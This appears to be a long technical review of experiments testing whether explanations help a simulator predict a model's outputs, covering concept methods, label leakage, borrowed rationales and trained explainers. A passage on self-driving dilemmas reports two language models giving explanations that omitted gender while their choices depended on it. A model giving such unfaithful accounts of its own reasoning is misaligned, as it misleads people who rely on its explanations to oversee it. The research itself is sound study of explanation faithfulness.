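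Each question comes from a template, a short scenario with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. The training questions use only some of the phrases, so the test questions contain both new phrases and new combinations of old ones. Mills and colleagues introduced this difference to make it harder for the simulator, GPT-4, to succeed by averaging the answers to similar questions. Each template had 500 training questions, and GPT-4's prompt included the ten most similar to the test question, with the teacher's answers and the explanations of those answers. The prompt did not include an explanation for the test question.

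The experiment compared four types of explanation. A counterfactual explanation showed a similar question that the teacher had answered differently. A rationalization was the teacher's own step-by-step account of its answer. The other two types each listed the 25 tokens with the highest scores, one using attention and the other using integrated gradients. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better.

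| Explanations in the prompt | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rationalization | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the control. The largest improvement on any topic came from counterfactuals, which cut the error on Flan-Alpaca's sycophancy questions from 0.19 to 0.15. The worst result came from Vicuna's rationalizations on situational awareness (what a model knows about its own circumstances), which raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27. That topic accounts for most of the poor average for Vicuna's rationalizations. On the other eleven topics, their error averaged about 0.08, the same as the control's.

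To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues built an artificial teacher that scored the five phrases in a question, multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without explanations, 0.30 with a vague description of which phrases mattered and in which direction, and 0.16 with a list of the weights and scores. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, even one made of numbers.

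However, explanations had far more room to improve GPT-4's predictions for the artificial teacher than for the two real ones. Without explanations, GPT-4 did worse on the artificial teacher than always guessing the average answer, which gave an error of 0.41, but it did clearly better than that baseline on the real teachers. Language models seem to answer these questions in ways that another language model can partly predict. The check shows that GPT-4 doesn't ignore explanations, but not whether its predictions would improve if an explanation added only modestly to what it could already guess.

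Ten people also made predictions for a sample covering five of the topics. Overall, no type of explanation clearly improved their predictions either. GPT-4 predicted more accurately than the people did on almost every topic.

These results are from 2023 and cover two small teacher models. Vicuna may have explained its own answers poorly where a stronger model would not, and Mayne and colleagues have since reported that language models' self-explanations do help predict the models' behavior.

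### Concepts and neutral labels

The next large test dealt with concept explanations. The teachers of Poché and colleagues were classifiers based on DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B. They sorted short biographies into ten occupations, tweets by emotion, and two sets of film reviews (IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes) into positive and negative. Making a concept explanation took four steps:

1. Run many texts through the teacher and record the activity in its second-to-last layer.
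2. Look for patterns in that activity, and treat each pattern as a concept.
3. Describe each concept in words.
4. Calculate how much each concept contributes to each class.

For the second step, they compared five methods. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) splits the activity into parts that add up without cancelling each other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to reproduce the activity using few concepts at a time. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for patterns that vary independently. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) capture as much information as possible in a few patterns. As a baseline, they also skipped this step and treated each neuron as a concept.

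To describe a concept, they either listed the five words that activated it most or chose the best match from a set of labels proposed by OpenAI's o1 model. They measured a concept's contribution by gradient × input. If $u_i$ is how active concept $i$ is in a text and $f$ is the teacher's output, the contribution is

$$\varphi_i=u_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}$$

Some methods produced up to 500 concepts, so the prompt included only those that made up at least 5% of the total contribution to at least one class.

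The test has three phases. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and, unless it is a control, a global explanation listing the concepts that matter for each class. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the teacher's outputs, sometimes with a local explanation of each one. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without further explanations. Some prompts skip the learning phase. The teacher had misclassified half of the 40 texts, so that the simulator could not succeed just by guessing the true class, a precaution Hase and Bansal also took.

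One of the prompts shows what a concept explanation can add. It lists two concepts that count towards "dentist". The words for the first are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which the simulator would have assumed were relevant anyway. The words for the second are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". The teacher's association between dentists and India can't be guessed from the meaning of "dentist", and a simulator given this information could predict some of the teacher's mistakes.

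When GPT-4o-mini knew the names of the classes, its scores with and without explanations were statistically indistinguishable. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they replaced the class names with neutral labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". With neutral labels, the explanations clearly improved its scores. Local explanations didn't seem to help a simulator that already had the global one.

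Neutral labels make the task harder, but they also give explanations a new way to help. If an explanation links Class_8 to "dentistry", "dentist" and "dental", the simulator can infer that Class_8 means "dentist" and go back to classifying the biographies itself. Without a learning phase in the prompt, the control student can't connect labels with occupations and has to guess. A learning phase makes the connection possible, but it includes only about two biographies for each of the ten occupations, and the teacher got half of all the examples wrong. Some of the gain from explanations must therefore come from decoding the labels, which requires no understanding of how the teacher decides. The published comparison can't show how much. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a 2026 follow-up, found that explanations changed simulators' predictions only slightly.

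### Ranking the concept methods

A simulation accuracy of 60% is harder to reach with ten occupations to choose from than with two kinds of review. Poché and colleagues therefore compared methods only within the same setting (the same texts, teacher, prompt type and so on) and counted wins. A method's rank depends on how many of its rivals it matches or beats at least half the time. This makes very different settings comparable but ignores the size of each win, so with 20 test texts, a lead of one text counts as much as a lead of ten.

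These are the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator:

| Concept method | All settings | Biographies | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

NMF ranked first on every dataset, but it works only when the teacher's activations are never negative. Poché and colleagues had to alter and retrain DistilBERT and T5 to meet this condition, so there are no NMF results for the unaltered models. Overall, PCA and SVD did worse than no explanation.

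The control's rank varies most between datasets. Every method beat it with ten occupations, even SVD, but only NMF beat it on IMDb. Label decoding would produce this pattern, since a few examples are enough to tell apart two neutral labels, but not ten labels. Other differences between the datasets could also explain it.

The lists of five words did better overall than the labels from o1, which did worse on IMDb than giving no explanation. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators still don't understand the teacher, mainly because the concepts are hard to describe in words.

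They repeated part of the experiment with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three simulators ranked NMF first, and no two rankings differed by more than two swaps between neighbours. The average Kendall's τ between the rankings is about 0.87, compared with 0.52 for the trained students of Pruthi and colleagues. But the repeat covered only the biographies and tweets and the two altered teachers. The simulators are also more alike than a BERT and a BiLSTM, because all three apply a broad knowledge of language to the same prompt. If they share a shortcut, such as decoding the labels, they will also agree about which explanations make that shortcut easiest.

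### Explaining a related case

In both of these tests, the simulator reads about earlier decisions and has to apply what it learns to inputs that may have little in common with them. Counterfactual simulation uses only one case and a variation on it, so it measures how well an explanation covers inputs close to that case. Poché and colleagues contrast it with their own test, which covers the teacher's behavior in general.

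The 2026 experiments on Wikipedia questions used this second design, with GPT-5-mini as the simulator and Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as teachers. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini read the first question, the teacher's answer and usually an explanation of that answer, then predicted the teacher's answer to the second question. The two questions could differ a lot. In one pair, the first asks what the Islamic State proclaimed itself to be in 2015 (a trick question, because the passage gives the year as 2014), and the second asks what type of group it is.

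The researchers compared six kinds of explanation. Three put the results of a feature attribution method into fixed templates, which name the most important sentence in the passage, the most important word, or both. For a question about who patented a compound engine in 1805, the word template gives only "Arthur", while the sentence template quotes the whole sentence about Arthur Woolf and his patent. For the fourth kind, a language model rewrote the attribution results as a fluent sentence. The last two came from the teacher, which either explained its answer afterwards or reasoned step by step before answering (a chain-of-thought rationale).

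Chain-of-thought rationales helped most, raising the share of exactly matching answers by 24.0 points for Llama, 22.3 for Qwen and 18.4 for Mistral. Important sentences added 16.9, 14.7 and 9.9 points, while important words made almost no difference (between −1.1 and +0.6). The rationales were about as long as the sentence explanations, at 31 to 36 words on average, so length doesn't explain why they helped more. Explanations the teacher gave afterwards were shorter, at 21 to 26 words, and added only 3 to 5 points.

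With Llama as the teacher, randomly chosen sentences from the passage added 4.5 points on average, and sentences chosen by the attribution method added 12 points more than that. This difference doesn't show that the chosen sentences revealed how Llama works. GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, and a sentence that answers one question may well help with another about the same subject. A random sentence would help in this way less often, whatever Llama had relied on.

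Some of the differences are hard to explain by the information each template contains. The template that names both a sentence and a word quotes the same sentence as the sentence template, but it gained only 8.9 points for Llama, about half the sentence template's gain. Adding the word "Arthur" can't remove information from the sentence. GPT-5-mini must have responded to the change in presentation, perhaps by giving the single word too much weight.

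The choice of simulator also matters. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's chain-of-thought rationales fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points, while the gain from important sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9. The two simulators made exactly the same prediction for 53% of the questions when given rationales, but for only 29% when given sentences. This may be partly because a simulator without the passage often can't tell whether the second question has an answer. The instructions allow it to reply that there is none, and the two models did so at different rates. The researchers take the DeepSeek results as broad support for their findings. That seems right for the rationales, but the size of the sentence gain depends heavily on the simulator.

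### Borrowed reasoning

A chain-of-thought rationale could help a student predict its teacher's answers because it reflects how that teacher reasons, or because it contains facts and reasoning that would help anyone answer questions about the passage. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini one model's rationale and asked it to predict another model's answer. The table shows the gain in exact matches in percentage points.

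| Model to predict | With Llama's rationale | With Mistral's rationale | With Qwen's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own rationales worked best for predicting that model, but borrowed ones kept between 79% and 98% of the gain, so most of the benefit depends little on which model wrote the rationale. On average, a model's own rationales added 3.1 points more than borrowed ones for Llama, 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. The smallest gap, between Qwen's and Mistral's rationales when predicting Qwen, was 5 questions out of 1,204, which could easily be chance. The largest, between Llama's and Mistral's when predicting Llama, was 60 questions.

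A rationale borrowed from another model is a stricter control than a random sentence because it is relevant, fluent and usually right about the passage. Subtracting the gain from the borrowed rationale gives an estimate of how much the explanation reveals about this particular teacher. Llama's gain then falls from 24 points to about 3. This estimate may be too low, because the three models could reason in similar ways, so that a rationale from one also correctly describes the others.

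### The same explanations, read and learned

The researchers also trained a student, a small version of Qwen2.5, on the same kinds of explanation. They fine-tuned it with a LoRA adapter for two passes over the training data, and trained the control student on the teacher's answers alone. In the test, both students received the second question of each pair and its passage, but no explanation. The table compares the Qwen2.5 student's gains with those of GPT-5-mini for two of the teachers, in percentage points.

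| Explanation | Llama, in the prompt | Llama, trained | Mistral, in the prompt | Mistral, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought rationale | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |
| Important sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Reasons given afterwards | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Rewritten attribution | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Important word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

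Both kinds of student learned something from chain-of-thought rationales. Important sentences were the second-best explanation in the prompt but did not help in training. The student trained on Mistral gained slightly more from reasons given afterwards than from chain-of-thought rationales, though those reasons hardly helped GPT-5-mini.

For each kind of explanation, the researchers also checked whether the two students gained most from the same teachers, and found the strongest agreement for chain-of-thought rationales. For the templates, the published gains give a rank correlation of about −0.3 for sentences, −0.1 for sentences with a word, and 0.6 for words. The 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement because it ranks gains that are all close to zero.

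These correlations don't show whether the same kinds of explanation helped both students most, so the table of gains is more useful for choosing between sentences and rationales.

The two tests give different results partly because the students use the explanations differently. GPT-5-mini predicts with an explanation of the same passage in front of it, so it can succeed by using any helpful detail in the text. The trained student sees no explanation when it predicts, so it has to learn something from explanations of many other passages that applies to new ones. A sentence about Arthur Woolf's patent may answer another question about Woolf, but it can't help with a passage about Islamism. If the explanations had revealed a general tendency, such as picking the first date in a passage, they would have helped in both tests.

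Both measures are needed because people use explanations for different purposes. Someone who has just read why a bank refused her loan, and wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision, needs an explanation that helps her predict the outcome of a related case. An auditor who reads a hundred such explanations to predict decisions on other applicants needs to learn something lasting from them, and a quoted line from each application may not teach it.

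The two students also differ in size and prior knowledge, and only the trained one had the passage. Putting the passage in GPT-5-mini's prompt, both with and without the explanation, would remove the main difference. If the gain from important sentences then disappeared, GPT-5-mini had been using them as a substitute for the missing passage. If most of the gain remained, the sentences gave GPT-5-mini information about the teacher that the trained student did not learn.

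## Imitating the teacher or just solving the task

A student can match an accurate teacher using only what it already knows about the task. The film-review teacher was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that had never seen the teacher's decisions but judged every review correctly would match it 93.5% of the time. That is slightly more often than the BERT-base control student, which matched it 92.6% of the time after training on 2,000 of the teacher's decisions.

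The simulation gain has the same problem, because an explanation can also raise the score by making the student better at the task. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes this problem in tests on people, who may rely on their knowledge of the world instead of the explanations.

### How many errors the student must share

The teacher's errors are more informative, because a student that simply answers correctly will disagree with the teacher on all of them. Suppose the teacher is right on a share $a$ of the test items, and the student agrees with it on a share $A$. Even if the student matches every one of the teacher's correct answers, that accounts for only $a$ of the agreement. The rest, $A-a$, must come from items that the teacher got wrong, which make up $1-a$ of the test. The student therefore shares at least this fraction of the teacher's errors:

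$$\frac{A-a}{1-a}$$

When trained on 2,000 examples with the teacher's attention as the explanation, the BERT-base student agreed with its teacher on 95.2% of reviews. The formula gives $(0.952-0.935)/(1-0.935)$, so the student shared at least 26% of the teacher's errors. This assumes that the teacher was also 93.5% accurate on the reviews used to test the student, which Pruthi and colleagues took from the teacher's own test set. The formula gives a negative number for the control student, so that student may have shared none of the teacher's errors.

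The true share can be much higher than the minimum, because a real student won't match every correct answer. When there are only two labels, the student's own accuracy $s$ is enough to calculate the share exactly:

$$\frac{1+A-a-s}{2(1-a)}$$

If the student with attention explanations were itself right on 93.5% of reviews, for example, it would share 63% of the teacher's errors.

The minimum is more useful when the teacher makes more errors on the test. If the teacher is wrong on half the items, a student that agrees with it on 70% of all items must share at least 40% of its errors.

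Shared errors still don't prove that the explanations taught the student anything. Some reviews would mislead almost any classifier, such as one that praises a film sarcastically. Sometimes the label is wrong, and both models give the sensible answer. Models that learned from similar text are also likely to make similar mistakes, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs can pick up some of its mistakes without any explanations. The student would have to share more errors with the teacher than the control student does. The 26% doesn't show this, since the control student may have shared just as many.

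### Simulators that never saw the teacher

In their 2026 follow-up to ConSim, Poché and colleagues found high agreement even when the simulator had no information about the teacher. They used six datasets: biographies, news articles, two sets of film reviews and two sets of texts labelled by emotion. The teacher for each was a ready-made classifier. For the biographies and one of the emotion sets, the simulator chose between three labels that the teacher often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. As in ConSim, the teacher was wrong on half the texts. They drew 50 random samples instead of ConSim's five, and each score covered 100 predictions instead of 20.

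They first repeated ConSim's comparison of concept methods with these new teachers and a new simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The ranking was broadly the same. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF that handles negative activations beat the control, while PCA and SVD again ranked near the bottom. The team then rewrote the prompt to place each explanation next to its example, describe importance in words such as "highly supportive", and have the simulator predict one text at a time. This raised most scores but did not change the overall pattern.

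The main experiment compared seven versions of the prompt. All seven described the task and named the classes, and none explained the texts to be predicted. One control prompt contained nothing else, and the other added 20 texts with the teacher's outputs. The remaining five prompts contained explanations, and the table compares each with the control that had the same examples. "Unclear" means the difference was not statistically significant.

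| Explanations in the prompt | Qwen-3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts for each class, no examples | Better | Better | Better | Unclear |
| Concepts for each class, with examples | Better | Unclear | Better | Worse |
| Concepts for each class and each example | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
| Important words in each example | Better | Unclear | Unclear | Worse |
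| A rationale for each example | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Worse |

Where concepts helped, they generally added only one to three points. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation. Poché and colleagues suggest this may be because it was the weakest of the four simulators.

The poor result for rationales is weak evidence about rationales in general. The teachers were classifiers that can't write, so a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote the rationales. It could generate reasons why a biography might belong to a surgeon, but it had no special information about why the teacher predicted that.

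On several datasets, simulators that saw only the task description and class names, with no teacher outputs or explanations, agreed with the teacher more than 70% of the time. They must therefore have shared at least 40% of its errors, and those shared errors can only have come from the texts and from what the simulators already knew. Without this control, an experimenter who saw 70% agreement on a balanced test could easily mistake it for knowledge of the teacher.

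On the IMDb reviews, the simulators solved the task almost perfectly but failed to imitate the teacher. Given only the class names, every simulator labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly. Across all the prompts, the simulators agreed with the teacher on between 45% and 53% of the reviews. A simulator that is right on 95% of these reviews and agrees with the teacher on 50% shares only 5% of the teacher's errors.

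Adding examples or explanations often left the predictions unchanged. Any two of the seven prompts led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts on average. Very different concepts could also produce equal scores. For the dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" included "dentistry" and "teeth". The main concept from SVD included "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor", and counted against "dentist". Both methods averaged 71.2%. This may be because the simulator would have assumed the first concept anyway, while the second, even if it described the teacher correctly, affected few biographies.

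Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" generally lowered the scores, perhaps because the instruction implied that the simulator should sometimes depart from its own answer without specifying when.

Explanations helped most clearly on texts with easily confused emotions, where the simulators had to distinguish anger from annoyance and neutral, or admiration from approval and caring. Without explanations, the simulators did worse on these texts than on others, so they had more room to improve. They also couldn't rely on knowing the right answer, since the line between anger and annoyance depends partly on where the data's labellers drew it. An explanation could show where that line falls. But any classifier trained on the same labels would have learned roughly the same line, so even this gain may not be specific to the teacher.

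Poché and colleagues take all this as evidence that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove they ignored the explanations.

### Naming the class as its own explanation

ConSim used neutral labels, such as Class_0, to stop simulators from classifying the texts themselves, but an explanation can reveal what the labels stand for. To measure this effect, Poché and colleagues created an explanation that only reveals the labels' meanings. In this explanation, called classes-as-concepts, each class is its own concept. If Class_0 stands for "surgeon", the explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon".

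This explanation contains no information about how the teacher decides. With the class names visible, it changed scores by 0.2 points, which was not significant. When neutral labels replaced them, it ranked first, beating the control by 13.8 points and the best real method, the sparse autoencoder, by 2.2.

The sparse autoencoder therefore gained about 11.6 points over the control when the labels were neutral, but at most about two points when the class names were visible. Most of the 11.6 points probably came from the simulators working out what the labels meant. Some may reflect real information about the teacher that the simulators didn't use when they could classify the texts themselves, and the experiment can't separate the two. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fix the problem, because synonyms and related words can also reveal the class.

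The result shows that the simulators could use explanations when they needed to know what Class_0 meant. So when class names were visible, they probably had little need for explanations, rather than being unable to understand them.

All four simulators had fewer than 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, and Poché and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger or better models. The simulators' training data also almost certainly included these datasets or very similar tasks. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it might also be better at solving the task and need the explanation even less.

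They recommend including more of the teacher's errors in the test and adding a baseline that only leaks the labels. They also recommend using several simulators, preferably strong ones, reporting results for each separately, and running enough random samples to report the size of an effect as well as its significance. The tasks they recommend are ones that a simulator can't easily solve with what it learned in training.

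### When language models explain their own answers

Mayne and colleagues found larger gains in a test where knowing the right answers was less useful. Their 18 teachers were language models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A teacher chose between two answers to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained its choice. A simulator then predicted the teacher's answer about a very similar case.

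For six of the seven datasets, the second case was another record from the same table that differed from the first in at most two features. Using existing records avoided the impossible cases that automatic editing can create, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one of two groups. There were 7,000 pairs in all.

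On the six datasets with true answers, the teachers were right 39% to 67% of the time on average, so a simulator that knew every true answer would often disagree with them. But the simulators were also language models, and could guess a teacher's answer by judging the case themselves. When they saw the teacher's first answer without an explanation, they predicted its second answer correctly 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the teacher. With explanations, accuracy for GPT-5.2 rose 9.6 points, from 72.5% to 82.1%. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points.

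The averages hide large differences between datasets. Explanations removed 42.8% of the simulators' errors on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas, where explanations from some teachers made the predictions worse. Stronger simulators also gained less. Qwen3-32B improved by 11.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 4.8, partly because Gemini 3 Flash was already right 79% of the time without explanations. (Gemini 3 Flash also made far fewer predictions, so the two may not have faced the same mix of cases.)

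Without explanations, the simulators often expected the teacher to change its answer when it didn't, and some of the gain came from correcting this mistake. Explanations reduced Qwen3-32B's rate of this mistake from 38.8% to 20.4% of the cases where the teacher's answer stayed the same. An explanation could prevent the mistake by describing what the teacher relied on, or just by making the teacher's first answer look well supported. Comparing the simulators with a rule that always repeats the teacher's first answer would help show how much of the gain requires any understanding of the explanation.

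### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested how much any plausible explanation would help by replacing each teacher's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They excluded simulators from either family. The table shows the share of the simulators' errors that each kind of explanation removed, averaged over up to three strong models per family.

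| Teacher's family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better than those borrowed from other models in every family. The differences were all statistically significant but amounted to only about 0.5 to 1.2 points of simulation accuracy, and borrowed explanations kept 88% to 95% of the benefit. Borrowed rationales also kept most of the gain in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where Llama's rationales added 18.2 points on average for the other two models, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself.

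One case shows what a model's own explanation can add. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, while Sonnet cited her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. A second employee had a higher degree and had been at her company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer about the second employee correctly when given that model's own explanation, and wrongly when given the other model's.

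Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, meaning knowledge that an outsider couldn't get from their inputs and outputs. In an online summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that this needn't involve observing their own reasoning, since a model may have learned facts about itself in training. I think an even simpler explanation is possible. A model that gives a lot of weight to salary will probably mention salary when it explains anyone's decision, including its own. Its explanations would then fit its decisions better than another model's explanations would, even if it had no knowledge of itself. Researchers could test this by asking each model to explain a decision that it believes another model made.

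As with the Wikipedia questions, the explanations may be more informative than the small differences suggest, because a borrowed explanation is equally true of any model that relies on the same features.

### Explanations that misled every simulator

Mayne and colleagues also counted how often all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 12.9% for the smallest Gemma model, and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the larger open models and the proprietary models they list.

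In one dilemma, a car carrying four men could either continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women crossing against a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Both explained that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people, and neither mentioned gender. But when the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, both models chose to swerve.

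Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading", but the count doesn't show that the explanation caused the mistake. The simulators might have been wrong without it. A teacher can also give different answers to the same question, and no explanation can make those answers fully predictable. The team used repeated answers from Qwen3-32B to calculate how well a simulator could do if it always predicted the model's most common answer. The result implies an accuracy of about 94%, so the remaining 6% could account for much of that model's 7.4% rate of misleading explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit is about 97%, so inconsistency can explain less than half of its 6.2% rate.

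### Testing for knowledge of one teacher

When Pruthi and colleagues tested people, they too chose reviews so that the teacher was wrong on half of them. Like people, their student models could judge the reviews themselves instead of imitating the teacher, but the teacher was wrong on only about 6.5% of its test set. Reporting agreement separately for the teacher's correct and incorrect answers would have taken almost no extra work.

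Too many teacher errors would create a new shortcut. If the teacher were wrong on every item in a two-class test, a student could score 100% by working out the correct answer and giving the other one. If the teacher is wrong on half the items, always answering correctly and always answering incorrectly both score 50%. Even then, as the simulators that saw only class names show, an experimenter needs a control with no information about the teacher to measure how many errors the student would share anyway.

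A researcher could also use borrowed explanations to test highlights. In the film-review experiment, this would mean training a second classifier on the same reviews and giving its highlights to another student, using only reviews on which both classifiers gave the same output. If those highlights helped the student imitate the first classifier as much as the first classifier's own did, the original gain came from information about film reviews or about classifiers in general.

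On an unfamiliar task, the student can't use most of its prior knowledge. The artificial teacher that Mills and colleagues built is an extreme case, and good explanations of it clearly helped GPT-4. But the researchers knew the rule and could write it down, whereas an explanation method has to discover what a real model does. A better test might be to train an ordinary classifier on an arbitrary rule, then check whether explanations of its decisions help a student that can't guess the rule from the meaning of the labels.

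Researchers could also keep a familiar task and test students only on cases where two teachers give different answers, as GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did about the second employee. A student that just solves the task gives the same answer for both teachers. If there are only two possible answers, that answer matches only one of them, so the student scores 50% across the two teachers, however good it is at the task.

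## Training explanations to raise the student's score

Once researchers can score an explanation, they can also train an explanation method to score higher. Treviso and Martins did this under test-time access, where an explainer and a student can succeed by using a code for the teacher's answers. With Fernandes and colleagues, they later trained explanations for the train-only version of the test. Their method, Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), adjusts the explainer so that the student imitates the teacher better on inputs that come without explanations. Training doesn't reward a code for the teacher's answers, because the student couldn't use it on those inputs.

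### One training problem inside another

In the inner problem, the student learns from the teacher's outputs and explanations through attention regularisation, as before. If $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $\phi$ for the explainer's adjustable settings, the student looks for

$$\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x),T(x))+\beta\,L_{\text{expl}}(E_S(S_\theta,x),E_\phi(T,x))\big]$$

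Here $L_{\text{sim}}$ penalizes the student for disagreeing with the teacher's output. $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the KL divergence between the explanation of the teacher, $E_\phi(T,x)$, and the explanation taken from the student's attention, $E_S(S_\theta,x)$. $\beta$ sets the weight given to the explanations.

The outer problem is to find the explainer settings that produce the best student:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x'),T(x'))\big]$$

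The student did not train on the inputs $x'$, and the explanation term is absent. The teacher stays fixed, so the explainer can't raise the score by making the teacher easier to imitate.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new student from start to finish after every small change to $\phi$. SMaT lets the student take a single training step, then asks how a change in the explanations would have changed the result of that step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the student's training loss, $\eta$ the step size, and $h$ the gradient of the outer loss after the step. By the chain rule, the gradient for the explainer is

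$$-\eta\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}\right)^{\top}h$$

Following this gradient downhill brings $g$ closer to the direction of $h$, so the explainer shifts towards explanations that change the student in ways that also reduce its errors on unexplained inputs.

The student and explainer then continue training from where they are, instead of starting with a new student each time. Fernandes and colleagues use an extra trial step to calculate the explainer's gradient, then discard that step, because this made training more stable. Looking only one step ahead saves a great deal of computing, but it probably undervalues explanations whose benefits take many steps to appear.

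### Choosing among attention heads

A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. The small ELECTRA model in the film-review experiment has 48. Researchers who use attention as an explanation usually average all the heads, or only those in the last layer, without knowing which ones are informative. SMaT learns a weight $\lambda_h$ for each head:

$$E_\phi(T,x)=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h\lambda_h s^h\Big),\qquad \lambda=\text{sparsemax}(\phi)$$

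The vector $s^h$ holds head $h$'s raw attention score for each token, averaged over the positions that attend to that token. Like softmax, sparsemax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, but it sets small shares to exactly zero. Given 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax returns about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax returns 0.6, 0.4 and 0. After training, only a few heads have nonzero weight.

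SMaT's results depend heavily on the choice between sparsemax and softmax. On one task, judging the quality of translations, students trained with SMaT reached a correlation of 0.863 with the teacher under sparsemax but only 0.744 under softmax, below the control student's 0.772. The score for the fixed average over all heads also fell, from 0.819 to 0.735. The teacher has no learned weights in that average, so the drop presumably comes from the student, which always learns to weight its own heads. Some of SMaT's success therefore depends on how the student uses the explanations.

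### Results on three tasks

Fernandes and colleagues compared SMaT with a control student and with five fixed explainers: gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients, attention from all layers and attention from the last layer. The table shows the median score of five students, as a percentage for film reviews and images (CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object) and as a correlation for translation quality.

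| Task | Examples | Control | Best fixed explainer | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.72 | 84.83 (gradient × input) | 91.48 |
| | 1,000 | 83.44 | 85.72 (attention, all layers) | 92.56 |
| | 2,000 | 84.84 | 91.47 (attention, last layer) | 92.84 |
| Images | 2,250 | 81.16 | 82.53 (attention, all layers) | 83.09 |
| | 4,500 | 84.02 | 84.81 (attention, all layers) | 85.42 |
| | 9,000 | 85.20 | 85.92 (attention, all layers) | 85.96 |
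| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 (attention, all layers) | 0.816 |
| | 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.854 (gradient norm) | 0.863 |
| | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 (gradient norm) | 0.856 |

SMaT starts from the average over all layers, so its improvement over that explainer comes from training. On film reviews with 1,000 examples, training raised the gain over the control student from 2.3 points to 9.1. SMaT students given 500 examples did as well as students given 2,000 examples and last-layer attention.

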